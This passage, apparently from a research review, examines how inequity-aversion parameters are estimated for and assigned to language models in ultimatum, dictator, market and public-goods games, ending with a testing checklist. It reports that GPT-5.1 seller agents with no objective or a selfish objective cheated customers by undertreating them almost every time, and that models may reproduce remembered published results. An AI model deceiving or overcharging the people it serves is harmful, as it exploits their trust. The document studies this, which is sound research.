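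The villagers offered 19% on average, which is low because they had been told that the smallest offer earns the most if responders care only about money. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Sonnet 4.5 37%, GPT-4o 34% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 28%. GPT-4 (23%) and Opus 4.1 (20%) were close to the villagers' average. Kimi K1.5 (6%), DeepSeek-R1 (4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2%) offered far less.

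The villagers offered a smaller share of the sum as the stakes rose. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered. Nine models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, whereas prior earnings had no significant effect on the villagers' offers.

Polachek and colleagues also ran a dictator version. Five of the ten models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. No values of α and β predict this, because the threat of refusal can only raise an offer in the formula. For these five models, a single fitted pair of parameters would describe neither game well.

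### An α that its own data contradict

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, report an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small Google model older than Gemma 3, and also report that it accepted practically any positive offer. These results conflict, because a responder with α = 0.454 should refuse any offer below 0.454/1.908, or 24%, of the total.

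The likely reason is that the pots were small, between 2 and 10 units, and offers were in whole units. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. But 1 unit out of 3 is a third of the pot, and if the formula uses that share as the acceptance threshold, it gives an α of 1 even for a responder who has refused no positive offer. A responder who accepted a single unit from every pot would get an average α of 0.34 across the pots of 3 to 10, and a few refusals of single units would raise that figure. The 0.454 is therefore probably an artefact of the small pots, and Gemma-7B looks close to selfish as a responder.

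The β has a different weakness, because Corazzini and colleagues derive it from ultimatum offers. When the prompts gave the players male or female names, the average offer was between 46% and 48% of the pot, and fear of refusal alone could explain offers that high. Many of the students Blanco and colleagues analysed also had a β larger than α, although Corazzini and colleagues present this as a reversal of the human pattern.

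Other evidence also suggests that models are lenient responders. Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, collected 400,000 ultimatum decisions from 17 open-source models, using prompts that described more or less selfish personalities. The share of fair offers fell from 91% with the least selfish personality to 17% with the most selfish. Acceptance rates changed much less, staying between 75% and 92%, whereas people with more selfish personalities punished more.

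### Competing over several rounds

One-off games cannot show whether a model's concern for others lasts. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro play repeated games. In one of them, two firms each choose a quantity *x* to produce, and each earns

*x*ᵢ × (15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

Two selfish firms would each produce 5 and earn 25, but if both cut production to 3.75, each would earn 28.1. Both agents started at 5. One then cut to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75.

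Yao and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour with a utility function that adds θ times the other agent's payoff and subtracts a penalty, with weight γ, for the difference between the two agents' quantities. The fitted θ rose from 0 to 1 over five rounds. When the experimenters made the opponent overproduce, the agent raised its own quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back. Near the end, θ fell to 0.6 and then to 0, as the agent took as much as it could for itself in the last round.

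A person with a fixed β would still mind being ahead in the last round. This agent behaved more like a self-interested player who cooperates as long as it has something to gain later. The fit cannot rule out self-interest, because one choice per round gives one equation for two unknown weights, so Yao and colleagues had to assume a value for one of them. In a second game, about sharing a network's capacity, the prompt explained that low bids benefit everyone and told the agent to match cooperation and punish exploitation, so the agent cooperated partly because it was told to.

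### Can a language model have an α?

A human subject who refuses 1.20 marks loses that money, but a language model that refuses loses nothing, even though the prompt in the study by Polachek and colleagues promises payment in cash. Fehr and Schmidt's parameters measure how much money people will give up to reduce inequality. Estimated for a model, they describe only which answers it produces. The ratings of imaginary settlements had a similar limit, since they described how people said they would feel and were a weak guide to choices about real money. The lack of real payment matters less in a simulation, because the modeller needs only answers that resemble human choices. But the estimates then hold only for prompts like those that produced them.

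Another problem is that models may recognize the games from published research. In one of the ultimatum games, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally." A model that has learned the published results can reproduce the average human offer without any stable tendency to make such offers, and it may then fail to match human behaviour in an unpublished game. Cook and colleagues found references to the literature in the models' reasoning, while Araujo and Uhlig judge from the explanations they collected that copying plays little or no role. Araujo and Uhlig's evidence is weaker, since a model can draw on a paper without mentioning it.

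*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a better test, which compares a standard game with versions that change the story, the numbers or the best answer. In one version of the ultimatum game, the responder receives 40 points for refusing. A responder maximising its points should refuse an offer of 33, but one repeating the textbook answer of accepting any offer will take it.

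Small changes in wording also affect the results. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, point out that many studies ignore the system prompt, the background text that sets a model's role before the conversation starts. Polachek and colleagues began their prompt by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating that instruction at the end raised the ultimatum offers of seven of the ten models, an effect that no theory of fairness explains.

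Some preferences can still be measured. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between risky investments were almost perfectly consistent and did not depend on irrelevant features of the menu. Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees. Fairness is probably harder to measure because it depends on who the other person is and what they deserve, details that a short prompt leaves the model to assume.

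### Do the estimates predict anything else?

Blanco and colleagues found that people's α and β predicted little of what they did in other games. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) ran a similar study on language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. In October 2026, they gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 choice tasks, including Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test and the budget lines of Andreoni and Miller. The models then played a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about a shared resource, in 500 different scenarios each.

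This test is stronger than most for two reasons. The prompt told the model exactly how its partner would behave, so a wrong guess about the partner could not be mistaken for selfishness. The statistical model also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and random lapses. Even so, preferences estimated from the 15 tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the three games, but preferences estimated from one game helped to predict choices in the others. This is a reason for modellers to measure a model's defaults in a game that resembles the planned simulation.

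Leaving out the environmental term, the utility function of Abels and colleagues is

*U* = *w* × [(1 − *a*) × own + *a* × other] − *e* × |own − other|,

where *w* is the weight on money, *a* is altruism and *e* is the weight on the gap. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, α = *e*/*w* − *a* and β = *e*/*w* + *a*. Since *a* cannot be negative, β can never be smaller than α. The function therefore cannot represent an agent that minds being behind more than being ahead, which is the usual assumption about people.

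### The newest models

None of the published α and β values describes the strongest models of late 2026. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) covers some recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, tested in October 2026. The models answered survey questions about motives on a scale from 1 to 6 while playing 200 personas. They overstated virtuous motives and understated malicious ones. If this carries over to games, their simulated populations would have too few spiteful and selfish members, but survey ratings have even lower stakes for a simulated person than games played for imaginary money.

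Results from an older model are a poor guide to how a newer one will behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation differs both between developers and between generations of models from the same developer. Ultimatum offers also changed between generations. Under identical instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 38%.

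A modeller therefore has to measure the model that the simulation will use. As with people, this requires varying the price of giving and including some choices in which the model has less than the other player. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the price, with a prompt in which every dollar the model gives up is worth $4 to the other player. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing only the story around them. If the estimates vary as much between stories as between models, they reflect the prompt rather than the model's preferences.

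## Giving a language model an inequity-averse utility function

After measuring how a language model treats others by default, a modeller can try to replace that default with chosen values of α and β. The modeller can describe the preference in the prompt, give the model a formula to maximise, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the desired answers). Prompts are easy to write and can differ from agent to agent, while fine-tuning needs new examples and a new training run for each type of agent.

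### Describing the preference in words

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) gave several of Charness and Rabin's dictator choices to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one of them, the chooser gets 400 either way and decides whether the other player gets 400 or 750. Horton began the question with a sentence such as "You only care about fairness between players" or "You only care about the total payoff of both players". The most capable of four versions of GPT-3 chose equal payoffs when told to care about fairness and the largest total when told to care about the total payoff. The three smaller versions mostly gave the same answer regardless of the sentence.

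Without such an instruction, the capable version chose the largest total and did not vary as people did. In the choice above, 31% of people had chosen equal payoffs and 69% had not. A simulated population therefore needs different instructions for different agents. Horton also checked whether the model had memorised the published results. It gave the share of people who chose equal payoffs as 59% instead of 31%, so it was probably not copying them.

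In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning call the GPT-3 results out of date and repeat the experiments with current models. Telling a model what preferences it has still changes its choices. Without such instructions, some models choose the largest total payoff and others tend to be selfish. The researchers also build samples of agents with different preferences, which come closer to human behaviour in more complicated two-stage games.

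However, Horton's fairness sentence does not describe an agent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6. Someone who cares only about fairness gives no weight to their own payoff, and would rather have (1, 1) than (10, 8). An agent with those parameters scores the two options 1 and 8.8, so it should choose (10, 8). The sentence also doesn't indicate that being behind and being ahead could matter to different degrees.

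#### Fair-minded sellers in a simulated market

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used almost the same sentence in a market where sellers, called experts, know better than customers what the customers need, as in car repair. Four experts and four customers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth 10 to them. The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, and the cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Experts set a price for each treatment in advance, but could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A customer who stayed away got 1.6.

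Erlei and Meub told some experts, "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", where Player B was the customer. They told a second group to maximise their own payoff and a third to maximise the total payoff, and gave a fourth no objective. The table compares 16-round markets, in which customers could not recognise individual experts, with a human experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.

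| Experts | Undertreatment | Expert's average profit per round | Customer's average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | −0.82 | 6.23 |

The fairness sentence almost eliminated cheating, but it did not produce equal payoffs. Experts given no objective cheated nearly every time, yet their payoffs were much closer to their customers'. Human experts received 1.6 when they stayed out of the market, which raises their average payoff. Humans cheated more often than the experts given the fairness sentence and less often than those given no objective, and a single sentence given to every expert cannot reproduce that mixture.

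Competition probably explains much of the inequality. Customers mostly looked for low prices, and on average almost four of them went to the same expert. The fair-minded experts charged an average of 4.4, barely above the average cost of 4 for honest treatment. Inequity-averse players also bid away their share in the markets with competing proposers that Fehr and Schmidt analysed, so a very unequal result does not prove that these experts ignored the instruction.

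The result was more equal when customers could see which treatment they had received, which stopped experts from overcharging. Profits averaged 0.85 for experts and 4.04 for customers, but the experts' average includes three of the four who usually had no customers. The expert who did have customers earned about 3.6 per round, close to each customer's 4.

The prices in a one-round version of this market suggest that the model could work out what an equal split requires. Fair-minded experts charged on average 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices, expert and customer each gain 4 from solving a small problem and 2 from solving a big one. Yet no customer came. An honest expert would have left customers with 3 on average, but one who always gave the cheap treatment would have left them with −1. Customers did not know which kind they faced, because assigning a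 preference to one agent does not reveal it to the others.

### Stating the objective as a formula

Words like "fair" also bring in whatever the model has learned about fairness. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide objects among people, given how much each person valued each object. In the basic version, they asked for a fair division without defining fairness. The models reached 92% to 94% of the largest possible total value, mostly by giving objects to whoever valued them most, even if some people received very little.

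Cookson and colleagues judged the divisions by envy-freeness up to one good. A division meets this criterion if nobody would prefer another person's objects to their own once a single object is removed from the other person's pile. Suppose one person values their own pile at 6 and someone else's at 10, and the best object in that other pile is worth 5 to them. Without that object, the other pile is worth 5, so the division passes for this person. A score of 100% means a division fully meets the criterion. The models averaged 35%, 36% and 17%, while a standard algorithm scored 100% and reached 86% of the largest total value.

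Defining the standard in the prompt as a kind of fairness improved the scores, but they still fell as people's total valuations became more unequal. Cookson and colleagues then stated the same condition as a plain mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or the division of goods. With this prompt, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro no longer fell, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured the total. Cookson and colleagues recommend stating a mathematical objective without the word "fairness", but their evidence comes from only two of the three models, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. They also told the models to answer without showing reasoning, which makes a mathematical problem harder.

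Envy-freeness up to one good is a rule for an outsider dividing things among others, whereas an inequity-averse agent weighs its own payoff against the gap between the players' payoffs. The lesson probably carries over to the Fehr–Schmidt function, but Cookson and colleagues did not test this. A prompt that applied the lesson would tell the agent to start from its own points, subtract 0.5 for each point the other player is ahead or 0.6 for each point it is ahead, and choose the option with the highest result. The prompt would not mention fairness, guilt or envy.

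If the program has the payoffs of every option, ordinary code can calculate the scores without errors and choose the best option. The language model is then needed only for tasks that code does badly, such as working out payoffs from a written description, guessing what others will do, or negotiating. The modeller can also add random errors to the scores with the logit formula, which gives more control over the amount of noise than the language model's own randomness.

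### Fine-tuning on choices from a utility function

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the agent needs no formula in its prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game that 112 people had played in an earlier experiment. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Prompts that described the model as purely self-interested or as moral both produced a lot of cooperation, and the choices still did not follow the payoffs in the way either preference implies.

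The utility function that Lu and colleagues use combines inequity aversion with Kantian morality, which means acting as one would want everyone to act:

*U* = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the player expects the other to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other used the same strategy) − α × (expected shortfall) − β × (expected lead).

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0, the player responds only to what they expect others to do. With κ = 1 and α = β = 0, they judge each strategy by the payoff they would get if both players adopted it.

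In one of the training examples, both players get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The player is equally likely to move first or second. Lu and colleagues set the player's beliefs to match human play, so it expects 28% of second movers to cooperate after the first mover cooperates and 11% to cooperate after the first mover defects. A selfish first mover therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates.

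The example shows why the choice of function matters. If the same calculation uses other parameters, the best strategy changes.

| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Kantian (κ = 0.5) | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.5, β = 0.6) | defect | cooperate | defect |

The inequity-averse player defects when moving first because a lone cooperator ends up 56 behind. That outcome is worth 34 − 0.5 × 56 = 6, which lowers the value of cooperating first to 27, compared with 40 for defecting. If the other player has already cooperated, the inequity-averse player cooperates too, because defecting would put it 56 ahead and be worth 90 − 0.6 × 56 = 56.4, compared with 81 for cooperating.

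Lu and colleagues trained one selfish agent (κ = 0) and one Kantian agent (κ = 0.5). Each learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, all including the reasoning as well as the answer. In 80% of these examples, the right answer differed from what other types of player, such as altruists, would choose. In both training sets α and β were zero, so neither agent learned inequity aversion. Lu and colleagues used the full function only to describe the agents' behaviour afterwards.

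| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish agent (trained on 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian agent (trained on 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Training moved the Kantian agent's κ most of the way to its target with only 400 examples, but both agents kept much of GPT-4o's original β. Lu and colleagues suggest that the small training set may explain some of the mismatch, and they caution that the estimates summarise the model's behaviour, not its internal computations.

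The ultimatum game, which was not part of the training, is a harder test. In one version, the responder can accept 15, which gives the proposer 85, or refuse, which gives both players 10. A selfish responder should accept, but the selfish agent refused every time. It also always proposed an equal split. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian should propose an unequal split and accept any offer, because refusals only waste money. The Kantian agent always proposed an equal split and accepted just 49% of unequal ones.

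A pricing experiment gave a similar result. Two agents sold competing products. Each would charge 1.47 when competing, but together they would earn the most at 1.93. Under the formula, a Kantian seller has a reason to charge more than 1.47, because both sellers would earn more if both charged more. Yet two Kantian agents set lower prices than two selfish agents or two untrained ones, and when the prompt encouraged competition they often went slightly below 1.47. Lu and colleagues see the low prices as a useful safeguard against collusion, but higher prices would score better under this utility function.

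The training therefore changed behaviour well beyond the prisoner's dilemma, but the agents did not follow the function in those other games. A modeller who fine-tunes an inequity-averse agent should include examples from several games and keep at least one game out of the training for testing. The training needed also depends on the model's default behaviour. When Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models, the models almost never cooperated without fine-tuning, so they would need to be trained towards fairness instead of away from it.

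### Checking that the agent follows its function

Asking an agent about its preferences or giving it a standard fairness test is not enough to predict how it will play. Abels and colleagues found that 15 such tests poorly predicted play in three games. They also examined how well instructions set a model's preferences, using 24 persona profiles that divided a person's concern between money, the gap between the players' payoffs and an environmental outcome. Some profiles put all the concern on one of these, and others split it between two or all three. The concern for money could be for oneself, the other player or both equally, and some personas liked inequality instead of disliking it.

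The prompts described these priorities in words, without a formula. Abels and colleagues then estimated the weights from each agent's choices. The estimated and intended weights had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the tests. Extreme instructions worked best. Agents told to care only about equality had an average estimated weight of 0.98 on it, against a target of 1.

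Agents followed intermediate instructions much less precisely. Those with an intended weight of one third on money had an average estimated weight of 0.47 in the games, and those with an intended weight of one half had 0.48. Estimates also varied by game. Agents told to care only about the environment had an estimated weight on it of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. In this scheme, an agent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 puts a weight of about 0.65 on money, nearly all of it its own, and 0.35 on the gap, which are the kinds of intermediate weights that verbal instructions did not reliably produce.

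To test whether the differences were more than noise, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios they had not used for estimation. One model assumed that agents had exactly the preferences in their instructions but could make mistakes. Another estimated both the preferences and the mistakes, and it predicted better in all three games, so the agents were departing from their instructions consistently. A modeller can run the same check by fitting α and β freely to half of an agent's choices. If the fitted values predict the other half clearly better than the assigned values do, the agent's preferences differ from the ones it was assigned.

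In most comparisons, estimates from one game predicted choices in another more accurately than assuming that the agent followed its instructions perfectly. Estimates from the game about preventing a shared loss best predicted choices in the other two. Estimates from the 15 tests were less useful because the models behaved differently in the tests than in the games. Without a persona, all three models weighted the other player's money about as heavily as their own in the tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. This was still true in the last round, when poor planning ahead could not explain it. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona and told the agents how their partners would behave, so agents facing unknown partners may be harder to predict.

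#### Comparing the agent with people step by step

Agents can also match the average human result for different reasons. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B a task that 764 people had done. Players chose a position from 1 to 9, where higher positions brought more reward but a greater risk of being caught by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, they played 60 rounds in pairs. Each pair was placed halfway between its two chosen positions and shared gains and losses equally.

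In both groups, cautious and bold partners moved towards each other. Okada and colleagues then estimated how much weight each player put on the partner's outcome when choosing a position. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. People also reacted about five times as strongly as agents to the distance from their partner. They responded to the partner's last move too, while the agents showed no detectable response to that move.

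The personas in this experiment described attitudes to risk, not to other people, so 0.21 reflects a default rather than a failed attempt to assign a preference. The personas worked well for risk. When playing alone, cautious agents chose an average position of 3.1, neutral agents 4.5 and bold agents 7.2. The difference in social weight may not apply to other models, since Okada and colleagues tested only one, which is no longer recent.

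The experiment also gives a reason to distrust what agents say about themselves. After each round, players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. People who put more weight on their partner's outcome took less credit for successes relative to the blame they accepted for failures. Among agents, this link disappeared once Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. How an agent divided credit and blame revealed little about how much it would give up for its partner.

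### A checklist for one agent

Suppose a modeller has used any of these methods to give an agent α = 0.5 and β = 0.6. The formulas for the standard games give exact predictions, which the modeller can check by asking each question several times in fresh conversations.

| Test | The agent should | If it does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Responder, offered 24 out of 100 | refuse | Accepting suggests an α below 0.46, or an agent that simply maximises points. |
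| Responder, offered 26 out of 100 | accept | Refusing suggests a higher α. Refusing 40 as well would mean an α above 2, or a rule that only equal splits are fair. |
| Proposer with 100 | offer 50 | A lower offer suggests a β below 0.5. A higher one may come from fear of refusal. |
| Dictator with 100 | give 50 | Giving nothing after offering 50 as proposer suggests that the earlier offer was strategic. |
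| Dictator choosing between (100, 0) and (86, 10) | choose (86, 10) | Keeping 100 suggests a β below 0.58. |
| Dictator choosing between (100, 0) and (84, 10) | keep 100 | Giving suggests a β above 0.62, or a general habit of choosing the generous option. |

The last two rows matter because most language models already give about half in an ordinary dictator game. With β = 0.6, the agent scores (100, 0) at 40, (86, 10) at 40.4 and (84, 10) at 39.6. These scores are so close that an agent that makes random errors will often choose the wrong option, so the modeller should also test allocations whose scores are further from 40, such as (95, 10), where the agent should give, and (70, 10), where it should keep the 100.

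In the public goods game, four players have 10 units each, and the pot returns *m* = 0.5 units to every player for each unit contributed. With *m* = 0.4, the agent would be indifferent between contributing and not, so its choice would not show whether it was following the utility function. The prompt should state what the other three players will do.

- If all three contribute 10, the agent should too, because contributing scores 20 and keeping its units scores 19. Keeping them suggests that β has no effect, or that the agent doubts the others will contribute.
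- If two contribute 10 and one contributes nothing, the agent should contribute nothing, because contributing scores 13.3 and keeping its units scores 16. Contributing anyway suggests that the agent is following a rule of cooperation or cares about the group's total.
- If all three contribute 5, the agent should contribute 5. Contributing 10 again suggests altruism, since it leaves the agent behind everyone else.

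If the agent fails one of these tests, the modeller should ask it to predict what others will do and to state the payoffs of each option. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that only 53% of first movers in the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate, but it nearly always cooperated itself. If the agent gets the payoffs wrong, it has misread the game, and changing α or β will not help.

The modeller should also repeat the responder test with an offer set by a die roll. The agent should still refuse 24. If it accepts 24 when a die sets the offer but refuses it when a person does, it is responding to intentions as well as payoffs, as many people do.

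Finally, the modeller should change the parameters and check that the choices change as the function predicts. If β falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the dictator's gift should drop from 50 to nothing, and the agent should stop contributing to the public good, even when everyone else contributes 10. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the responder should start accepting 24 and refuse only offers below about 14. If the agent still gives 50 when β is 0.4, it was probably never using β to choose.
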